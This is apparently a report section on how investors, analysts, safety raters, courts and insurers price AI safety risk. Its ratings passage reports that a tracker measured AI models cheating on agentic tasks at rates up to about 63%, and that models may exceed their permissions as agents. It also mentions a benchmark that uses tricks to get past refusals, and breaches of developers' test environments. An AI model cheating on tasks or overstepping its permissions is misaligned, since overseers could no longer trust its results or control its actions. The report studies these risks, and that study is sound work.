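
Companies sometimes threaten short sellers with lawsuits or accuse them of breaking the law. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* studied 266 companies that did so. Over the following year, their shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, or more than a fifth in total. The shares would probably have recovered if the short sellers had been spreading lies about sound companies. Lamont concludes that obstacles to short selling can leave shares very overpriced, and that the correction takes many months. But companies with something to hide may be the most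 likely to fight back, so his results don't show that short sellers are usually right about companies that ignore them.

The legal threats could still deter an AI safety report. A small research firm might be unable to afford years in court against a trillion-dollar developer, even if it were confident in its evidence. It would also have to explain how it got any internal documents. A report based on accounts or public product tests would be much easier to defend, which gives short sellers another reason not to investigate developers' internal safety practices.

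## Analysts and safety ratings

An analyst who doubts a developer's safety claims can say so without borrowing shares or risking bankruptcy. Analysts at banks and brokers each follow a group of companies, question their managers, and write notes for clients. A note usually gives a rating, such as buy, hold or sell, and a price target, which is the share price the analyst expects in about a year.

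### How a price target is built

Analysts typically forecast a company's revenue for several years, estimate how much will become profit, and judge what investors will pay for that profit. Seyfferth (2026), in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, reported that New Street Research set a target of $105 for Anthropic two days before it listed, and expected revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030. New Street may have used quite different steps, but these simple assumptions lead from that revenue to a similar target:

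1. Revenue in 2030 is $500 billion, and a fifth of it, $100 billion, is profit.
2. At the end of 2030, investors pay 20 times that profit, so the company is worth $2 trillion.
3. Investors require a return of 12% a year, so at the end of 2027 the company is worth $2 trillion / 1.12³, or $1.42 trillion.
4. Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares, so each is worth $107.

Safety risk could enter this calculation in several places.

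| Change to the assumptions | Target | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $107 | |
| A legal bill of $10 billion | $106 | 0.7% |
| All profits arrive six weeks late | $106 | 1.3% |
| All profits arrive a year late | $96 | 11% |
| Investors require 13% a year until 2030 instead of 12% | $104 | 2.6% |
| A 1% yearly chance of ruin until the end of 2030 | $104 | 3% |
| A 1% yearly chance of ruin that never goes away | $87 | 19% |

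The last two rows describe the same danger. An analyst who stops counting it in 2030 cuts the price target by $3, while one who remembers that buyers in 2030 will face it too cuts the target by $20. In the valuation formula used earlier, a price of 20 times profit implies a 5% gap between required return and growth (if the company pays out all its profit). An extra 1% hazard widens that gap to 6% and lowers the multiple to about 17.

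Even a $20 deduction for the risk of disaster is small compared with analysts' disagreements about growth. Needham's price target for Anthropic was $150, $45 above New Street's. An analyst could make the deduction and still publish one of the highest targets, and readers couldn't tell from the target alone that the analyst had deducted anything.

### What analysts are rewarded for

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokers between 1983 and 2000 to see who moved to more prestigious firms. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up, but among equally accurate analysts, so were those who were more optimistic than their peers. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped sell. The same shift toward optimism occurred across the whole market during the boom of the late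 1990s.

Investors can lose money by following such analysts. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that newly listed shares did worse when recommended by analysts at a bank that had underwritten the offering than when recommended by analysts elsewhere. In 2003, ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their research had served their investment-banking business, and agreed to separate the two. Both studies predate that settlement, so the bias may be smaller now.

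Analysts sometimes expose fraud, and in the study by Dyck and colleagues they uncovered almost as many cases as short sellers. But criticising a company can put an analyst's job at risk. In August 2001, Daniel Scotto of BNP Paribas warned investors to sell their holdings in Enron, the energy company, in a note titled "All Stressed Up and No Place to Go". The bank put him on leave within days and later dismissed him. On 8 November, when Enron admitted overstating its profits, 10 of the 15 analysts covering it still rated it a buy or strong buy. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

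Scotto could work from Enron's published accounts, but an analyst who suspects that a developer's test environments leak has no comparable documents to read. Warning of a rare disaster is also bad for an analyst's career, because an analyst, like a short seller, can be right about the odds and still look wrong for years.

### Who covers Anthropic

According to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026), three analysts rated Anthropic a strong buy, 11 a buy and three a hold by 2 December 2026. Their average price target of $131.09 was 19% above that afternoon's price. None of the analysts tracked by the data company FactSet recommended selling.

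Most of these analysts probably work for firms that did not help sell the shares. The Next Web reported in June that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs would lead the offering, with JPMorgan also on the deal. US rules bar underwriters from publishing research on a company for ten days after its listing, and banks often wait 25 days. Needham, Wedbush and Canaccord all published within five days, so none of them can have been an underwriter. Baird started about 11 days after the listing, so its timing doesn't show whether it was one.

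Analysts at the underwriting banks were therefore likely to begin coverage around the middle of December. The banks had earned large fees from the offering. *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026) gives the fees of the two lead banks. *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that put the total for all 22 underwriters at more than half a billion dollars. Firms outside the deal may also hope to work on the next offering.

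The conflict of interest doesn't seem to distort every number, since optimism about Anthropic is widespread even among banks that weren't paid for the offering. Goldman forecast that Anthropic's revenue would grow by just over 161% in 2027, while Needham, which had no part in the offering, forecast 156% (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*).

Bankers on the deal may have learned more about Anthropic than almost any other outsider, but they are not supposed to share what they learned with their colleagues in research. Faisal reports that Anthropic also took its own precautions, limiting some banks to four bankers each and sharing documents through a system that logged every page they viewed.

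### How the notes treat safety

Analysts' published arguments for buying Anthropic are mostly about growth. Needham cited demand for Anthropic's coding agents, Wedbush the early stage of AI adoption, and Canaccord the chance that Anthropic will become one of the most important business-technology companies. Ken Mahoney, a sceptical fund manager quoted by Chittum, worried mainly about whether the company could earn enough to justify nearly $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments.

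After Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, the Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless the company extended the delay, and said that expectations already allowed for short delays (MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026)). His assessment of the delay's cost is reasonable, since so short a delay costs little, but it leaves out the danger that prompted the delay.

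Baird's Rob Oliver rated the company a buy and called it a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears." The press account of his note doesn't mention any reduction in his valuation to reflect those fears. Press accounts are short, though, and the full note may contain a disaster scenario that only clients see. There also seems to be no public note that puts a price on AI safety at SpaceX, Alphabet or Microsoft.

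PitchBook (2026) came closer to rating safety in a scorecard it published before the listing. It gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and said the filing could move that score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on the scorecard. The uncertainty was about the founders' voting control and the future of the trust that elects directors. Those arrangements affect both who could stop an unsafe release and whether the mission could reduce profits, so an investor can't read the score as a measure of safety.

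The average price target even rose during two weeks of alarming safety news. Dina (2026) reported in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that five buy ratings had an average target of about $116 on the day of the listing. By 2 December, after the report of employees' fears and the training delay, the average was 13% higher. The rise suggests that the news discouraged few analysts, though it doesn't show that any of them became more optimistic, because new analysts had joined the average in the meantime.

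### The AI Safety Index

Some nonprofits grade AI companies' safety directly. The best-known grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

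Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, then averaged them within each area and averaged the six results.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Grade for existential safety | Answered the survey |
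| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI's C is 0.02 points short of a C+. If five experts graded each area, that gap would disappear if two of them had marked OpenAI one step higher in a single area. Averaging the areas also hides the grade that matters most for tail risk. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI overall, partly because of its B+ for sharing information, but both got a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

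All five developers that answered the survey ranked above all four that didn't. Careful companies may have less to hide, or the experts may have given low marks where they lacked evidence. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It is sensible for investors to mark down developers that don't disclose, for the reason Grossman gave, but a secretive developer with good safety practices could then fail.

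The institute can check some claims against outside evidence, including standard tests of released models, investigative journalism and whistleblower reports. But it can't independently verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information.

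The breaches of July 2026 came to light within weeks of the index ranking OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall. The experts had graded how much testing the companies did, but they could not inspect the test environments. This doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong, because a worse developer might not have noticed or disclosed such breaches.

A company's policies can also change between editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

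### Ratings that test the models

Two newer ratings are based on tests of the models instead of what companies write. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get past a model's refusals. The index is useful evidence about misuse, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still exceed its permissions when it works as an agent.

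Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which rates how models behave as agents. The security company Gray Swan runs the tracker and measured how often models cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference that a single grade for Google can't convey. The tests cover only models that outsiders can use, so they would miss problems with unreleased models.

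SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its ratings and the Future of Life Institute's are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, though the institute's own experts decide the grades.

Large investors are more familiar with the ESG ratings sold by companies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics. These mainly measure how much environmental, social and governance problems could hurt a company financially, which is closer to private loss than external loss. MSCI also grades companies relative to others in their industry, so a careless developer could get a good grade if its competitors were careless too. Neither firm seems to publish a separate rating for the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

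### How far ratings disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six major providers, including MSCI and Sustainalytics. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while correlations between the main credit ratings are above 0.9. At the average correlation, if one provider rates a company in the better half, another will agree only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

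"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" traced 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings to measurement, where providers judged the same quality using different evidence. Another 38% came from scope, because some providers included topics that others left out, and only 6% came from the weights they gave each topic. Investors therefore can't fix much of the problem by reweighting the scores to suit their own priorities. Providers' general impressions of a company also seemed to affect its scores, since a company that a provider scored well in one category tended to get good scores from that provider in others.

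AI safety ratings probably have the same problem and less evidence behind them. The Future of Life Institute rates Anthropic above OpenAI, but OpenAI's leading model does better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. Both results could be right, because the Institute grades a company's practices and Gray Swan measures how often a model cheats. xAI does badly in both.

### Whether grades move money

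The institute hopes that publishing grades will create "reputational pressure" on developers (Future of Life Institute). No study seems to have tested whether the grades affect share prices or investment. The July edition would have been a poor test because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed, and SpaceX, whose xAI fell from a D to an F, had been trading for less than four weeks.

Evidence from investment funds suggests that a simple rating can move a lot of money. In March 2016, the research company Morningstar began rating funds from one to five globes for sustainability, using information about their holdings that was already public. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) found that over the next 11 months, investors withdrew more than $12 billion from the funds with the fewest globes, while those with the most attracted more than $24 billion. The top-rated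 funds did not earn higher returns afterward.

A prominent AI safety grade might have a similar effect even if it contained nothing new to experts. But investors would respond just as readily to an inaccurate grade, and developers would have a reason to improve whatever the graders can see. Choosing between developers is also harder than choosing between funds, because savers have only a few frontier developers to invest in.

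### Investors' own questions

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft backed a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple backed a proposal asking the company to disclose its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for AI. Both proposals failed, and neither was about losing control of a model. Such proposals are usually advisory, but a large minority vote can embarrass managers into publishing more.

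This route is weakest at some of the developers that matter most. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1%, so on most matters they could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

Investors have more influence before they hand over their money. Calvello's column in Institutional Investor suggests that pension funds and other asset owners question the private equity managers who invest for them in companies that build on advanced AI. He would have them ask:

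- what safety controls the company has, and who outside it can verify them
- how the fund would learn that a control had failed, and how quickly
- who is accountable, and what the fund could lose if the AI harms a third party
- who has the authority to halt deployment, and whether they have ever used it
- whether the company follows any existing framework for preparing for AI risks

Several of these questions are about detection, and the third is about how much external loss could become private loss. The question about halting deployment is especially useful because a developer can't answer it well with talk alone. It can write a policy quickly, but halting a deployment delays its product and reduces its revenue. However, a company that has never halted a deployment may have been careless or may never have needed to.

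The questions are easy to ask, but a confident answer may be wrong. Before July, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic might have told investors in good faith that their test environments were isolated. The most important question is therefore who outside the company has verified such claims, and an investor would need to be willing not to invest if the answer was "nobody". That is hard when other buyers want the same shares, and impossible for an index fund.

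## When companies' safety claims prove false

A company may give investors false answers about its safety controls. US law can make it pay for doing so, and if the penalties were large and likely enough, investors could put more trust in what companies tell them. Nobody seems to have tested this on a frontier AI developer's safety claims, but a mining company, an aircraft maker and a robotaxi operator have all paid penalties for misleading accounts of a danger.

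| | Vale | Boeing | Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company said | All its dams had stability certificates | The 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft ever flown | Its car ran over a pedestrian |
| What it left out | The certificates were fraudulent, according to the SEC | Its own review board had found a safety problem | The car then dragged her more than 20 feet |
| How the public found out | The dam collapsed | A second crash, then investigations | California suspended its permits |
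| Time from the claim to that event | Up to three years | Three and a half months | Three weeks |
| Penalty for misleading people | $55.9 million | $200 million | $500,000 |

### Vale, Boeing and Cruise

Vale, a Brazilian miner, told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety. In January 2019, its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC (2022) alleged in a lawsuit that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale (2022) denied the allegations but settled the following year for $55.9 million, which included a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million of repaid gains and interest (SEC, 2023).

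If the SEC was right, asking who outside Vale had verified its claims would not have been enough for an investor, because the company could have produced the certificates. The investor would also have had to find out how Vale got them.

Vale's share price fell when the dam collapsed. The SEC put the loss at more than $4 billion, but this seems to cover only part of the company, since the São Paulo shares lost about a quarter of their value, or roughly $19 billion, on the first trading day after the collapse. Investors were reacting to the deaths and the lost production as well as to the false claims. In 2021, Vale agreed to pay Brazilian authorities about $7 billion for the damage, more than 100 times what it later paid for misleading investors. Prentice (2022) reported in *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* that when the SEC sued in April 2022,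 the shares dipped briefly and then traded about 1.3% higher.

Boeing's share price rose after the company made a misleading safety claim about the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an internal Boeing board concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) recounts the next few weeks from the SEC's order. By 20 November, the shares had fallen more than 11%, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, complained by email that Boeing was spending too much time "playing defense". He suggested cutting mention of the planned software redesign from a draft press release. The final version, released on 27 November, pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, didn't mention MCAS, and assured passengers that the aircraft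 was safe.

Boeing's shares then rose 4.8%, or nearly $9 billion. Some of that gain probably had other causes, because the S&P 500 rose 2.3% the day after the release. But investors could not have known that Boeing's own engineers wanted to redesign the software.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the total deaths in crashes of that model to 346, and Boeing's shares fell about 11% in two trading days. The next month, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the aircraft's certification. By then, Boeing's lawyers had shown him a chat message in which an employee admitted having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The SEC (2022) fined Boeing $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, and both settled without admitting or denying its findings. Boeing had already agreed to pay $2.5 billion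 to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), misled its regulators about a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her as it pulled over. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff tried to show the federal road-safety regulator a video the next morning, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon omitted the dragging. The company gave the regulator the full video the same day but never corrected the report.

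A regulator had the evidence within a day, but the public did not learn of it until 24 October, when the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. GM published its quarterly results the same day and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, so the suspension's effect on its share price can't be isolated.

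Cruise's $500,000 fine was trivial compared with losing the right to operate. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them. GM blamed cost and competition, so the misleading report explains at most part of that loss.

### What investors have to prove

Investors who lose money can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. They have to prove that:

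- the company made a statement that was false, or misleading because of what it left out
- the statement was material to a reasonable investor
- the company meant to deceive or was extremely reckless, which lawyers call scienter
- they relied on the statement when they traded
- their loss came from the truth emerging, and not from other bad news

Courts usually presume that investors relied on a false statement if the shares trade in an efficient market, on the theory that the statement affected the price everyone paid. The SEC has an easier task because it doesn't have to show that investors lost money, and it can bring a case for negligence alone, as it did against Boeing.

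A 1995 law makes private suits harder by requiring investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest the company knowingly or recklessly misled them before they can demand its internal documents. At an AI developer, they might need to show that managers had read a worrying test result before calling a model safe. Investors would have little way of knowing that without an insider's help or a regulator's findings.

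The wording of a safety claim also matters. These are hypothetical statements by a developer:

| Statement | Likely treatment in court |
| --- | --- |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery, too vague for investors to rely on |
| "We believe our models are safe" | An opinion, usually protected if the company honestly holds it and doesn't hide facts that undercut it |
| "We expect to solve this problem next year" | A forecast, usually protected if it comes with specific warnings |
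| "Our test environments have no internet connection" | A fact, so investors can sue if it is false |

In March 2025, the judge in the investor suit against GM and Cruise let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, and over the statement that they ran with "the human out of the loop", since humans helped to operate them. The judge did not let investors sue over "fully driverless". Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, treat that phrase as puffery, but Alston & Bird (2025) says the judge rejected the claim because a reasonable investor would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

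She also found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had tried to "cover up the truth" about the crash (Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Must Battle Investors’ Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025)). In February 2026, however, she dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers because other people had made the statements still in dispute, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, GM's own lawyers. The rest of the case was still going more than two and a half years after the accident, with investors asking in late May 2026 to sue as a group (Law360's case page, *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023)).

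### No suit without a price fall

Shareholder suits over false safety claims usually follow a fall in the share price, because investors who haven't lost money have nothing to claim. In August 2025, shareholders sued Tesla, alleging that it had concealed the risk that its self-driving cars were dangerous. Cars had sped and entered the wrong lane during its first public robotaxi test, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the shares fell 6.1% over two trading days, a loss of about $68 billion in market value.

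The law therefore can't do much to correct a market that ignores a danger. If investors don't care about a risk, exposing a false claim about it won't move the price, and the company will owe them nothing. Investors are most likely to ignore a risk when the harm falls on other people.

Even a real loss can be hard to prove. Both sides usually hire economists to run event studies, which matter when a judge decides whether investors can sue as a group and again later in the case, as Johannesson and colleagues explain. If Anthropic's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 6%, a one-day fall would have to reach about 12% to meet the usual statistical threshold. At the company's market value on 30 November, a fall of that size would be roughly $170 billion. Courts don't always insist on this threshold, but Anthropic's lawyers would surely cite it.

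Revealing the truth can also raise a company's share price, as METR's finding about Anthropic's faster research might have done if Anthropic had been listed. Shareholders would then have had no loss to claim.

Stricter rules apply to the document a company files when it lists. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers don't have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and the statutory protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. But damages still depend on the share price. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 and sold at $76 could claim up to $7 a share if a false statement in the filing caused the fall. Someone who still held them at $106.45 on 30 November would usually have nothing to claim, even if the filing was false.

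Shareholders can partly avoid this problem by suing the directors on the company's behalf. Boeing's directors settled such a suit for $237.5 million, according to Cooley PubCo. The shareholders argued that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and had ignored a red flag. Because this kind of suit is about oversight, shareholders don't have to prove that the company made a false statement or that its share price fell. They still have to show that the directors failed badly and that the failure harmed the company.

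### The suit over Tesla's self-driving claims

In an earlier suit, investors accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of misleading them from 2019 to 2023 about the safety, abilities and progress of the company's self-driving technology. A district court dismissed the suit in September 2024, ruling that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024)).

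The funds appealed and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The judges read the safety claims narrowly. In their reading, Musk had said that people drove more safely with the technology than without it, not that the cars drove more safely than people, and Tesla had told drivers to stay fully attentive. The judges also found that at least four of his eight statements about when full autonomy would arrive were opinions, and that the funds hadn't shown he disbelieved them.

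The judges also found no strong sign of scienter. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the funds couldn't show that he had learned anything from this that contradicted his statements. Two confidential witnesses described what they had seen themselves, but what Musk knew remained speculation. He sold a lot of shares, but only after the bad news came out, and he did so to pay for Twitter.

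Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology was highly complex and might progress more slowly than planned, which made fraud harder to infer. The warnings of catastrophe in Anthropic's filing could help the company in the same way if investors sued it over a safety failure.

In January 2026, the judges refused to rehear the case (Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026)). Their ruling doesn't bind other courts. They also didn't decide what caused the investors' losses, so the ruling doesn't show whether the share price had reflected the technology's real safety. But in April 2026, Tesla used the ruling to ask the Texas court to dismiss the newer robotaxi suit, arguing that it had defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*).

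Tesla's customers have got further in court than its investors. In August 2025, a judge let California drivers sue as a group over Tesla's claims about its cars' self-driving abilities (Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025)). The drivers say they paid for something they didn't get, so their case doesn't depend on a fall in the share price. The judge has not decided whether they are right.

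### Cases about exaggerated AI

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies that claimed to use AI they didn't have, a practice known as AI-washing.

| Date | Target | Claim the SEC disputed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty |
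| January 2025 | Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
| April 2025 | Founder of Nate, a private shopping app | Its AI completed customers' purchases | Civil and criminal fraud charges |

The Nate case shows that fraud rules also protect investors in private companies, so they apply to OpenAI too. None of the four cases concerned a safety control. The closest case came from a different regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, which in November 2024 accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. But that case was about what the product could do, not how carefully Evolv had developed it.

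Pao and colleagues report that the SEC has set up a unit to look into misuse of AI and false claims about it. The agency also planned to use its 2026 inspections to review what firms say about their AI.

Private suits have become much more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts federal class actions, in which investors sue as a group:

| Year | AI-related suits | Cybersecurity suits |
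| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 15 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 | 0 |

In the first half of 2026, AI-related cases made up only 13% of investor lawsuits but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the market value that the sued companies lost on the days the alleged truth came out. The $385 billion includes any losses caused by other news on those days, so it greatly overstates what investors could recover.

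Cornerstone sorts AI suits by the defendant's business, such as AI development or data centres, and has no category for safety practices. The closest category is self-driving cars, with only four of the 72 AI-related suits since 2020 and none in the first half of 2026. Nobody seems to have brought a securities class action over a frontier developer's safety practices. The small number of cybersecurity suits suggests such cases might stay rare even now that more developers are listed. Hacks seldom move share prices much, and a leaky test environment is a similar kind of failure.

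### What California and New York make developers publish

State officials can enforce California's SB 53 without proving that a share price fell or an investor lost money. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer must produce | Who sees it |
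| --- | --- |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft | Public |
| A report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Public |
| Regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally | State officials |
| Notice of a critical safety incident, within 15 days | State officials, with anonymised yearly summaries for the public from 2027 |

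The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value.

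New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The safety framework is probably the most useful of these documents for investors, because they can compare its commitments with what the developer does. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and to publish and justify any major change within 30 days. A developer that promised to stop training at a certain level of danger but continued past it would be breaking the law. But developers choose their own thresholds, can describe them vaguely, and can redact trade secrets and security details.

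Investors won't see most of the information that would help them detect a hidden problem. The fears employees voiced in November were about unreleased models, and developers tell state officials in confidence about the risks of using those models internally. Officials may not learn of some serious failures either. The July break-ins hurt nobody, and most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe.

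Employees who report a hidden danger have some legal protection. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, but only if their job involves working on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The law doesn't protect a salesperson who sees a worrying log, or a safety researcher who talks to a journalist or a short seller. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

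Federal securities law also offers whistleblowers money. Someone whose tip leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of them, or $20 million to $60 million in a case the size of Boeing's. But the SEC pays only for tips about violations of securities law, so an engineer would have to show that the company misled investors, not just that it took a terrible risk.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

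The easiest way for a company to avoid liability for false safety claims is to make no claims about safety. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over silence alone under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers false statements. They have to show that the silence made something else the company said misleading.

Vague claims carry nearly as little legal risk. In August 2025, a judge dismissed a suit that accused the software company GitLab of overstating its AI, partly because the company had used phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". Three former employees alleged that the product underperformed, but none identified a specific feature that fell short. Pao and colleagues expect companies to shift toward "broader, less precise descriptions" of their AI after rulings like this. Investors can more easily challenge an exact figure, such as the rate at which a model refuses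 dangerous requests, than a developer's statement that it believes its model is safe.

Kierans and colleagues expect thorough documentation to lower a responsible developer's liability, and they cite aviation and nuclear power as examples. Aviation regulators require detailed records of how companies build and test software, and they think this has helped innovation by making it clearer what companies are liable for. The 737 MAX complicates the aviation example. Boeing worked under those rules, yet two employees got the flight-control software MCAS left out of the pilots' manuals and didn't tell the regulator that it now operated at ordinary flying speeds.

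Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different kinds of liability. Thorough records can help a careful developer show after an accident that it took reasonable precautions, but in a securities suit, plaintiffs can challenge any precise public statement. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to record everything and publish very little. SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose something, but it doesn't require them to run the same tests or report the results in the same form. They can therefore comply while telling investors little that anyone could prove false.

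## Insurers

If a court orders an AI company to pay for harm, the company's insurer may owe part of the damages, so the insurer has a reason to find out how safe the company is before anything goes wrong.

### How an insurer sets a premium

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, its running costs, and the cost of being ready for a bad year. To be ready, the insurer holds capital, and its investors want a return on that capital:

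premium = expected loss + costs + required return × capital

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents to serve customers, and each has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim this year. The expected loss is $20,000 per company, and checking clients and handling claims costs another $8,000. If the agents fail independently, the insurer should expect 20 claims in an average year and about 32 in the worst year in 200. To survive that year, it needs $12 million in capital beyond its expected losses. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, this adds $1,200 to each premium.

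Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model. Each still has about a 2% chance of a claim, but half of that risk comes from a 1% chance that a flaw in the model affects all of them at once.

| | Unrelated failures | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per company | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Costs per company | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | 32 | 1,000 |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $12 million | $980 million |
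| Charge for capital per company | $1,200 | $98,000 |
| Premium | $29,200 | $126,000 |

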